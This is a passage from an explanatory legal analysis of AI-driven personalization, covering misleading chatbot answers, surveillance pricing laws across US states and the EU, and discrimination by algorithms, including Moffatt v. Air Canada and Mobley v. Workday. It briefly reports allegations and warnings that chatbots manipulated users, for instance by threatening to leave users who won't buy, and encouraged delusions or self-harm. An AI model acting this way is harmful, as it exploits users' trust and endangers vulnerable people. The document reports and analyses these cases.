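The Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU, so a retailer with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, describes these fines as part of a separate enforcement reform, so the main threat to large companies depends on a second proposal also becoming law. National authorities could still impose their own fines, and in cross-border cases the maximum would be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

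### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The main US federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. If a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

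Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so a company cannot win simply by showing that most people understood. But the FTC acts in the public interest and is unlikely to pursue one wrong answer to one customer. Ben cannot sue under Section 5 himself and would have to sue under a state consumer protection law. Most states have one modeled loosely on Section 5, and many allow private claims.

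Unfairness covers harmful conduct even when it deceives no one. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Ben could hardly avoid a sales tactic he couldn't see. His loss may be small, but the FTC can add up small losses across many customers.

Evidence about other users helps a company most here, because benefits to them are weighed against the harm. A retailer could argue that its assistant saves most shoppers time and money. The FTC's best answer would be that customers could have those benefits without the manipulation, so the retailer should have to show that the manipulation itself did some good.

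A chatbot's operator may also break these rules by misdescribing how it uses personal information or by exploiting a user's trust in a commercial setting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*. In a 2024 blog post that it has since removed, the FTC warned against chatbots that exploit their relationships with users, for instance by threatening to leave a user who won't buy something. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of earlier FTC investigations to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

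States have been more active, and some of their laws are more specific. Utah bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from using what a user types to choose or customize advertisements. To enforce this rule, an authority would only have to show that the supplier used the information this way, not how a typical user would respond.

Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Courts have not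 yet decided whether the allegations are true. Private injury suits raise separate questions of product liability.

Bringing a case this way avoids part of the problem with personalized answers. Every conversation may be different, but the alleged deception is a safety claim that OpenAI made to the public. The states can use individual conversations as evidence that the claim was false. OpenAI could answer that most conversations are harmless, which might help if reasonable people take "safe" to mean "usually safe". It would help less with parents, who could reasonably expect more from a product their children use. The defendant is also the provider, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public under its own name.

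### The airline that disowned its chatbot

In a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told one customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people traveling because of a death in the family.

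The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, and that page stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and paid full fare, 794.98 Canadian dollars for the flight there and 845.38 for the flight back. An employee had said on the phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that anyone had mentioned the rule against late claims.

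Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17 and spent months corresponding with the airline. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline would update it. Air Canada still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

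Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another, and should not have to check one against the other. Finally, the airline relied on the terms of its contract but never gave the tribunal a copy.

Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, that it had failed to do so, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the inaccurate statement. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

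A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and the airline presented a weak case. But the decision is a useful example for Ben because Rivers never asked how many other customers had received the right answer, since the airline's duty was to Moffatt. He also didn't ask who had built the chatbot, so the airline, which had deployed it, had to pay regardless of any claim it might have had against a supplier.

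Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so a company could cite thorough tests and a very low error rate in its defense. Such evidence would not have helped UPC, because under the EU directive a false statement can be misleading however careful the company was.

Osborne Clarke's *AI-Driven Hyper-Personalisation* (2025) advises companies to limit the risk by keeping information such as cancellation terms and product warnings out of some forms of personalization, because the law may require fixed wording. If the retailer had done this, Ben would have seen the same bedroom warning as Anna.

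Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Without it, the main written evidence of the airline's policy would have been the webpage, which was correct.

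## May a company charge each customer a different price?

The site showed Ben the price he would pay for the heater at the checkout, $95, so nobody misled him about it. He objects that Anna's price was $80. If the retailer worked out his price from his data, it used personalized pricing, which critics and several statutes call surveillance pricing.

Charging each customer a different price is usually legal. Neither EU nor US federal law generally requires a shop to charge everyone the same, but a price can still break the law if it discriminates against a protected group. The EU and New York require sellers to disclose personalized prices, and several American states have banned them for some goods. The European Commission wants to ban them where they would harm children or vulnerable people.

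### Does it happen?

In January 2025, FTC staff published early findings about companies that sell pricing tools and advice to retailers. PBS's *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* reports that grocers, clothing companies and others were using these firms to help individualize online prices. The data used for this included shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in an online cart. The firms had at least 250 clients between them. Because the staff described the tools through hypothetical examples, the findings are only weak evidence of how often anyone pays more, though they are good evidence of what retailers can buy.

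In one example, the system shows higher-priced baby thermometers first to a shopper it has profiled as a new parent. The shopper may spend more even though no price has changed, so a law that covers only prices would probably not apply. Ben's assistant did much the same when it suggested the larger heater.

The best-known test came in December 2025. The consumer organization Consumer Reports and the progressive policy group Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers in four cities look up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost from $3.99 to $4.79. The largest gap for a single product was 23 percent. A household of four might spend roughly $1,200 more on groceries each year if such differences persisted, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's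 *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*.

That last figure is an extrapolation that assumes a family consistently gets the higher prices. If the software assigned prices at random, most families would pay less for some items and more for others, and much of the difference would even out.

Instacart replied that the prices came from randomized tests that did not use personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. The researchers had shown that prices differed, but not that personal data was the cause. *Seattle Advances Ban on Surveillance Pricing, Targeting Grocery Giants* (Sundberg, 2026) accordingly describes the tests as pricing experiments on unknowing customers. Campaigners and officials often cite the tests to support bans on surveillance pricing, but if Instacart's account is right, most of those bans would not have applied to the tests.

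Prices that change with a shopper's location are clearer examples. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation, cited by New York's City Council, in which Target's app showed the same television at $499 or $599 depending on whether the shopper was in the store or the parking lot. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors over prices that changed with location. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes another test, in which a San Francisco reporter changed a browser's location and found that the same New York hotel rooms cost less for people in Phoenix. But location can divide customers into large groups without revealing anything else about them, and these prices are much less individualized than a price calculated for one person.

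Smalley notes that public evidence of individualized pricing remains limited. Companies often deny doing it, and outsiders can rarely check. Delta Air Lines told investors in July 2025 that AI would help set a fifth of its domestic fares by the end of the year. When senators objected, the airline replied that it did not use personal data to set individual prices. Both statements could be true, since a program can calculate fares from demand alone.

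On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to document the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices. Each company has 45 days from receiving the order to respond. James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the inquiry is a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law.

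### Who gains from it?

The economic argument for personalized prices is that they can let a seller serve people who could not afford the normal price. Suppose the retailer pays $50 for each heater. A wealthy customer would pay up to $120 for one and a poorer customer up to $80. If the retailer must charge everyone the same price, it will charge $120, because one sale at that price earns $70 and two sales at $80 earn only $60. The poorer customer then goes without a heater. With personalized prices, the retailer can also sell to the poorer customer for $80, and the wealthy customer still pays $120.

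Now suppose the wealthy customer would pay at most $100. The best single price is then $80, because two sales at that price earn a profit of $60, while one sale at $100 earns $50. Both customers get a heater for $80. Personalized pricing would raise the wealthy customer's price to $100 and do nothing for the other. The practice can therefore help poorer buyers in some markets and benefit only the shop in others, and a legislator can't tell in advance which will happen.

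The limited evidence on whether customers benefit is mixed. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) ran a pricing experiment with business customers of the recruitment website ZipRecruiter. They estimated that personalized prices would earn 19 percent more profit than the best single price. More than 60 percent of customers would benefit, but customers as a whole would lose because the minority's losses would exceed the majority's gains. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider research that some consumers gain and others lose, and that consumers are less likely to benefit as the techniques become more sophisticated.

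Competition should limit the losses, since Ben can buy his heater elsewhere, but it works less well when only some sellers have the data. The FTC cites work by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that consumers can then be worse off than if every seller, or none, could personalize prices.

Another problem with the argument is that what people are willing to pay depends not only on their income but also on how badly they need the product and whether they can buy it elsewhere. New York's City Council cited a whistleblower from a ride-sharing company who alleged that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. A pricing program that detects desperation may well charge poor people more. If Ben has no car and the nearest shop is an hour away by bus, he may accept a price that a richer customer would refuse.

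Other objections would stand even if the average price fell. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that shoppers have always had the advantage of sellers setting prices without knowing who they are, and that they are now losing it. In *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, Schwartz (2026) describes personalized pricing as one bitter result of companies collecting ever more personal data. A lower price for Anna answers neither objection, because the retailer had to use data about her to offer it.

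### What does a notice tell the customer?

The EU relies mainly on disclosure. Since May 2022, its Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers, before they buy, if a price "was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". The seller does not have to reveal which data it used, how much personalisation changed the price or what anyone else paid. The rule does not cover dynamic pricing that involves no automated decisions about the buyer.

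New York's law has applied since November 10, 2025. When an algorithm uses a New Yorker's personal data to set a price, the seller must state clearly: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation.

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, challenged the law in federal court before it took effect. It argued that the law violated retailers' freedom of speech by making them put an ominous notice next to prices that were often discounts. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025. US states can generally require businesses to give plain factual information about what they sell if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose. Rakoff found that the notice was accurate and that the state had good reason to want shoppers to know how a seller had set a price.

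The notice is accurate, but it does not help Ben much. If the retailer used personal data for both customers, he and Anna would see the same notice, and neither would learn who was paying more. He could log out, open a private browsing window and see whether the price changed, a precaution the FTC mentions. But if every website carried the notice, many shoppers would probably stop reading it.

The FTC's proposed policy statement of August 2026 would require more. Where consumers reasonably expect a price to be the same for everyone, a seller would have to disclose that the price is personalized, on what basis, and from what types of data. The FTC concedes that Congress has not given it authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, and relies instead on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices.

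*FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the agency's examples. A seller could meet the standard by explaining that it used earlier purchases through the same account to estimate what the customer would pay. Calling the price "specially selected" could be misleading, because it does not tell the customer that the seller used personal data. The proposal also treats it as deceptive to let customers believe they are getting a loyalty discount when they are paying extra because of data about their disposable income.

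This would give Ben something he could act on, but the proposal has two weaknesses. First, the duty depends on what consumers expect. If personalized prices became common and everyone knew it, a shop could argue that nobody expected a uniform price any more, so it had nothing to disclose. Second, the statement would be guidance with no legal force of its own, as Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) notes with approval. The public had until September 25, 2026 to comment, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

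Guidance could still matter if Ben sues under a state consumer protection law. Courts applying many of these laws look to the FTC to decide what counts as unfair or deceptive, and Lent and colleagues expect that a final statement may influence how courts interpret the laws.

### Is the gap a surcharge or a discount?

Banning all personalized prices would also ban things that shoppers like, such as loyalty points, student discounts and coupons for people who have not bought anything in a while. Lawmakers have therefore tried to forbid personalized increases and permit discounts. But any difference between two customers' prices is both an increase for the one who pays more and a discount for the one who pays less.

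The retailer could list the heater at $80 and add $15 for Ben, because his history suggests he will pay it. Or it could list the heater at $95 and send Anna a $15 coupon, because her history suggests she will leave without one. Either way, Anna pays $80 and Ben pays $95, and the retailer uses the same data and earns the same profit. Most people would call the first version a surcharge on Ben and the second a discount for Anna.

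Some laws depend on whether a price is described as an increase or a discount. Maryland forbids using personal data to set a "higher" price for one customer, but exempts certain promotions and offers meant to keep customers. Connecticut requires some online sellers to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", but not if the price is discounted. A seller can take advantage of such rules by raising its list price for everyone and then giving personal discounts. Few customers might pay the list price, but it would make everyone else's price look like a discount. If an algorithm set every price individually, there might be no ordinary price, and a court would have to decide what "higher" meant.

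New Jersey requires sellers to publish the conditions for a discount and offer it uniformly to everyone who meets them. A seller may offer fifteen dollars off to anyone who joins its mailing list, but not a coupon that appears only because an algorithm expects a particular customer to leave. A pending New York bill is similar. For most businesses, it might allow only strictly uniform benefits within a loyalty program, according to *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a guide to the new statutes by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

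This closes most of the loophole, but it also rules out the unadvertised discount for someone who can't afford the normal price, which is the best argument for personalized pricing. A shop could still openly offer a discount to a group such as welfare recipients. Customers would have to know about it and prove that they qualified, and some would not bother.

Businesses make a version of this objection. Uber's delivery service lets restaurants offer discounts based on a customer's searches and past orders. Uber's spokesperson told Kim that New York City's ban would make it harder for small restaurants to compete with national chains. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, replied that the bill would not affect discounts. She is right about ordinary discounts, since the council's examples of permitted ones include buy-one-get-one-free deals, loyalty programs, and reductions for students and veterans.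 But a discount based on someone's search history does not obviously belong on that list, so Uber's concern seems reasonable.

*Partnership testimony on surveillance pricing* (2026), from the business group Partnership for New York City, adds that the city and the state would define permitted discounts differently. It predicts that companies would drop all pricing programs that use data rather than risk penalties from both. Companies have an interest in making that prediction, but a small chain without a legal department might well drop its programs.

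### What do the bans cover?

By early December 2026, three states and one city had enacted bans on personalized pricing, and two more bills had passed in New York:

| Place | What the ban covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Untaxed food from stores of at least 15,000 square feet and from delivery services | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retail sellers and third-party delivery services, whatever they sell | Signed; applies from July 1, 2027 |
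| New Jersey | Groceries, including cleaning products, toiletries and pet food | Signed; applies from August 1, 2027 |
| Seattle | Groceries | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York State | Goods and services generally | Passed on June 4, 2026; unsigned in mid-November |
| New York City | Goods and services, online or in person | Passed on November 12, 2026; awaiting the mayor's signature on December 4 |

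The grocery laws don't cover the heater. Connecticut's ban would cover it from July 2027, and the two New York measures would cover it if they became law. Until then, Ben's price is probably lawful in every state, although in New York he should get the notice.

The state bill's future is uncertain. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law, but New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, and supporters fear that Governor Kathy Hochul will weaken it this way. The city's bill has better prospects. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports it, and under the city's charter a bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) listed the bill as still awaiting his decision.

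Definitions also vary. Maryland's statute bans "dynamic pricing", but defines it as setting a personalized price based on the customer's data. A store there can still raise the price of ice cream for everyone on a hot day. The New York bills define surveillance pricing as using an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. A purely random price test, like the one Instacart described, would remain legal under that definition. The state bill also exempts some insurance and credit, where prices normally depend on the individual.

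The federal Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stops states from regulating air fares, so a state ban would probably not apply to Delta even if it did personalize its prices. Only Congress or a federal agency could impose such a rule on airlines. The FTC has no power over airlines under its general consumer protection law because the Department of Transportation has that role. The FTC can include airlines in a market study, but it may have limited power to act on what it learns.

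### Who can enforce a ban, and against whom?

In Maryland, only the attorney general's office can enforce the law. The office must first give the company 45 days to correct a violation, and a company that does so in time faces no enforcement action. A retailer can change a pricing program in minutes, so this comes close to exempting first offenses from any penalty. The law also states that a violation gives customers no right to sue under any Maryland law.

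Lent and colleagues describe New Jersey's statute as the first state law to let consumers sue over personalized prices. The state treats a violation as consumer fraud, which can bring triple damages. Triple damages on a $15 overcharge are $45, too little to pay for a lawyer unless many customers can sue together.

New York's state bill would leave enforcement to the attorney general. A first violation could cost a company up to $5,000, and each later one up to $20,000. An earlier version let consumers sue, and Consumer Reports' *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* urges the governor to restore that right. DCWP, New York City's consumer protection agency, asked for the same right in the city's bill. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected that combining this right with such broad definitions would "open the floodgates" to speculative lawsuits. That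 risk is real, but if consumers can't sue, enforcement depends on an agency finding violations that customers cannot see.

Whether the city's fines, which can reach $1,000 for each unlawful transaction, deter the retailer depends largely on detection. If the retailer gains $15 from each personalized increase and pays the maximum fine whenever the city catches it, breaking the law is profitable only if the city penalizes fewer than 1.5 percent of those sales. Customers acting alone would probably not expose that many violations. An investigator with access to the pricing program might, because a single faulty rule could affect thousands of sales. Small businesses would get a chance to correct violations before paying a fine, according to The Chief's *Council bans companies from pricing based on personal data* (2026).

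Responsibility falls first on the seller, which in Ben's case is the deployer. Maryland's law applies whether the seller collected the data itself or bought it. The New York measures would cover service providers too, so a company that ran a pricing program for the retailer could also be liable. A provider whose language model only repeats a price from the retailer's database has a good argument that it did not set the price.

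Google's Direct Offers pilot, in which Google's AI decides which shoppers see a retailer's discounts, would be harder to classify because the two companies together produce a price for a particular person that neither chose alone. The discount might also fail a test of uniform eligibility, since the retailer cannot publish the conditions if only Google's AI determines them.

### A ban that depends on harm

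The European Commission has proposed a narrower rule in Article 13 of its Digital Fairness Act. The article would forbid personalized pricing based on profiling when three conditions are met, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains:

- The customer is a minor or vulnerable.
- The trader knows this "with reasonable certainty".
- The trader uses the pricing in a way that is "reasonably likely to cause harm".

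This approach would still allow most discounts, including a lower price for a poorer customer, so it would avoid much of the trouble with the American bans. But it would not protect Ben. He is an adult, and being willing to pay $95 for a heater does not make him vulnerable in the Act's sense. He would still have only the right to know that an automated system had personalized his price.

The proposal's summary leaves unclear whether paying more is itself a harm. If an extra $15 is enough, almost every personalized increase would meet the third condition, so the condition adds little. If the customer must suffer something worse, such as debt, an authority would have to show that a single price caused it, and few cases would succeed.

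The knowledge condition may be the easiest to avoid. Like the Act's advertising rule, Article 13 would not oblige traders to find out who is vulnerable, so a company that never asks is safer than one that does. A pricing program can exploit vulnerable people without labelling them as vulnerable. It might learn that people who shop at three in the morning and keep returning to the same page will pay 10 percent more. Some of them will be ill, grieving or in debt. The program would charge them extra without anyone at the company knowing why they were willing to pay it.

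An authority could reply that a company knows what its own system has inferred, but this is hard to argue if the system stored only a string of numbers and a price. The existing directive is stricter because its standard is what the trader could have foreseen, so a company gains less by not checking what its system does. Using the same standard in Article 13 would require the company to test what its pricing program does with the data it already has, but not to collect new data about its customers.

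## When does different treatment become unlawful discrimination?

Different treatment usually becomes unlawful discrimination only when it is tied to a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, religion, disability or age, in a field that the law covers, such as work, credit, housing or services. Otherwise, companies may treat customers differently for almost any reason. If the retailer charged Ben $95 because he usually buys expensive things, it treated him worse than Anna, but in most places it did not unlawfully discriminate against him.

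The characteristics protected by law vary by place and by field. In the EU, sellers of goods and services may not discriminate by ethnic origin or sex, but the directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only work and training. Many member states go further in their own laws. US federal law has detailed rules for jobs, housing and credit but no general rule for shops. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, bans racial discrimination in contracts, including purchases, and another statute covers disability. A customer who pays more because of her sex or religion mostly has to rely on state law.

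Suppose, then, that Ben belongs to an ethnic minority and suspects that this is why he paid more.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. Because the definition includes "would be", Ben doesn't have to find a real customer to compare himself with. He can argue that the retailer would have charged less to someone just like him from another ethnic group. If he proves this, the retailer generally cannot defend itself by showing that it had a good business reason for the higher price.

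Different treatment can be unlawful even if the retailer meant no harm. In a British case, a husband and wife, both 61, went to a public swimming pool. She got in free and he paid 75 pence, because the council let people of state pension age swim free, and that age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords ruled in 1990 that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners.

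Indirect discrimination involves a rule that looks neutral but puts people of one group at a particular disadvantage. The company can justify such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Covering the higher cost of delivery to Ben's district is a legitimate aim, but the retailer would have trouble defending a $15 surcharge if delivery there cost only $3 more.

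American law makes a similar distinction but puts more weight on intent. Disparate treatment requires proof that the company meant to treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact does not. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, a disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
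2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, so an American customer who pays more under a neutral-looking rule usually has no federal claim. A customer in the EU might have a legal claim in the same situation.

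### What does 45 out of 100 prove?

Suppose an assistant makes its best offer to 60 of 100 customers in one group and 45 of 100 in another. The lower rate divided by the higher is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of a disparity. The rule does not bind courts and was not written for retail, but people who test AI systems often use it.

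The ratio does not reflect how many people were compared. If both groups had the same chance of the offer, a gap of 15 or more between two groups of 100 would still occur by luck about 4 percent of the time. If 12 of 20 customers in one group and 9 of 20 in the other received the offer, the ratio would again be 0.75, but a gap at least that large would occur by luck more than 40 percent of the time.

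The figure also doesn't show what caused the gap. Perhaps the assistant makes the offer to 80 percent of loyalty-club members and 30 percent of non-members, whatever their group. If the first group has 60 members and the second has 30, it makes exactly 60 offers to the first group and 45 to the second. Membership then explains the whole gap, which is good evidence against direct discrimination. Ben could still argue that favoring members is indirect discrimination, and the retailer would have to justify it.

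Passing the four-fifths test also proves little. If 99 percent of one group and 96 percent of another get the warning about the heater, the ratio is 0.97, well above four-fifths, yet the second group misses the warning four times as often. For a rare but dangerous failure, the comparison should use the share of each group that got the bad result.

The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued in August 2026, lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies". That label is fair if someone relies on the ratio alone. But the list also includes Fisher's exact test, a standard way of checking whether a gap in a small sample could be due to chance. It is hard to see how anyone could properly investigate a disparity without such tools.

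### Proxies and guesses

A model can still sort people by ethnicity after a company deletes the ethnicity field from its customer database. A person's postcode, dialect, first name or browsing history can indicate their ethnicity, and a combination of these can do so quite accurately.

Using a proxy is no defense anywhere if the company picked it because it tracks ethnicity. Even the new, narrower US rule on credit still allows claims against lenders that use neutral criteria as proxies with discriminatory intent, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Some proxies match a characteristic so closely that a court will treat them as the characteristic itself, as happened with pension age in the swimming pool case. Most proxies match less closely. Many people outside an ethnic group live in the same district or share a dialect with it, so a rule based on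 district or dialect would normally be indirect discrimination.

In 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case from the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, where an electricity company had put its meters more than 19 feet up on poles in a mainly Roma district and at about head height elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper in the district complained that she could not read her meter. She was not Roma, but the Court ruled that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the practice put her at the same disadvantage as her neighbors. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the discrimination was direct or indirect. By the same logic, a customer who pays more because a pricing program rates her whole neighborhood poorly may have a claim, whatever her own ethnicity.

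The rules are harder to apply when a model infers a characteristic that nobody entered. For example, the assistant may have inferred Ben's ethnicity from his name and phrasing, and offered him worse deals ever since. In the EU, the retailer's ignorance would be a weak defense, because direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. UK law also protects people whom a company wrongly believes to have a protected characteristic, so Ben could complain even if the inference was wrong. The main obstacle is showing that ethnicity was the reason, because the data the system stored about him may correlate just as well with his income, age and heater preferences.

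In the US, the retailer could argue that it never knew, and so never intended to discriminate. Plaintiffs usually answered that argument with a disparate impact claim, where the law allowed one. A few state laws now address inferences directly. Greenberg Traurig explains that Maryland's grocery pricing law has a separate rule on data that identifies a protected characteristic "directly or by implication". Large food stores and delivery services may not use such data in selling to a customer if the effect is to deny that customer an advantage others get. Privacy law may also help, because some states require a company to get a customer's consent before it processes data that reveals race, religion or health. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that ordinary conversations with a chatbot can reveal all of these.

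### Many small differences

Personalization may harm a group through hundreds of slightly worse answers, even if no single decision is bad. Suppose the assistant mentions a cheaper product in 50 percent of its chats with one group and 47 percent with another. No customer would notice the difference, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.94. But if each mention saves a customer $10 and each customer has 100 chats a year, people in the second group save an average of $30 less per year than people in the first.

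Different treatment can be unlawful even when the harm it causes is not serious. In the Bulgarian case, the Court ruled that a "particular disadvantage" does not have to be serious or obvious. The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2024, in the case of a St. Louis police sergeant who said her department had transferred her because she was a woman. It held that a worker in that position has to show some harm, but not significant harm.

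A worker claiming disparate impact must also identify a particular practice, and it is not obvious which part of a language model to name. Title VII allows a court to treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis, and a neural network seems a good candidate for this treatment.

A difference in tone is harder to turn into a legal claim than a difference in advice. In experiments, models have talked down to users who seemed poorly educated, but one condescending reply is unlikely to amount to harassment, and it is hard to say how it harmed the customer. A difference in advice can be shown by counting how often each group was told about the cheaper heater.

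### Groups that no law protects

Often the customers who get the worse deal share no legally protected characteristic. They may write short messages, shop at night, or use an old phone. In the complaint experiment described earlier, most of the variation in remedies was unrelated to customers' social group. A customer who lost a refund because of that kind of variation has no claim under anti-discrimination law.

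A cluster may also mix several protected groups and so match none of them. A Danish lender once asked a Danish citizen born in what is now Bosnia and Herzegovina for extra proof of identity because his birthplace was outside the EU and a few neighboring countries. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that this was not ethnic discrimination, because country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin and the lender's rule did not single out any one ethnic group. On that reasoning, a model that gives worse terms to foreign-born customers of every background might carry less legal risk than one that disadvantages only Bosnians.

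In a 2022 article, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued that discrimination law should also protect groups that algorithms create, such as dog owners or sad teenagers. People cannot see that they belong to such a group and can do little to leave it, so she considers membership similar to a characteristic they were born with. One objection is that every pricing or ranking rule creates groups, so a company might have to justify all of them. Another is that most protected characteristics have historically been grounds for exclusion, unlike dog ownership.

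Legislatures can add particular groups instead. France bans discrimination based on where people live and on vulnerability caused by their economic situation, so a postcode there is a protected characteristic as well as a proxy for one. Massachusetts protects tenants who pay with public rental assistance. This approach is slower and will always miss groups that exist for a week inside one company's model, but it gives companies a list they can follow. For customers outside the listed groups, the rules on misleading and manipulative practices are probably more useful than a very broad discrimination law.

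### Suing the company that made the software

In the most important American case on who is liable for a discriminatory AI system, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, rather than the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the software and that all of them rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later.

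Workday replied that it only sold software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), the federal judge Rita Lin allowed the central part of the case to continue. Federal job discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had handed it the task of rejecting applicants, even though software did the rejecting. She distinguished this from software that applies an employer's own criteria "in a rote way".

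Lin supported this with a hypothetical. A vendor sells a tool that it knows will screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know could not be sued for intentional discrimination, so unless the vendor can be liable, nobody is. Lin's reasoning covers a vendor that knows what its tool does. But if the vendor doesn't know either, because the model learned the pattern by itself, nobody intended to discriminate, and disparate impact is the only claim left. Mobley's own case was left with only disparate impact claims after Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

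In May 2025, Lin provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim in a collective action. In July she included people whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored, ranked or screened, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that claims under California law also survived, because Workday has its headquarters there.

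On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective and to refuse separate class claims over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that the case involves three different features, that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each employer turns them on and configures them separately. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

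The last point is Workday's strongest if it holds up, because software that was switched off cannot have caused a rejection. But it rests on statements from applicants, most of whom would have heard nothing from most employers anyway, and a comparison of rejection rates could lead to a different conclusion. The plaintiffs' expert could not analyze age because the data Workday provided did not include it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

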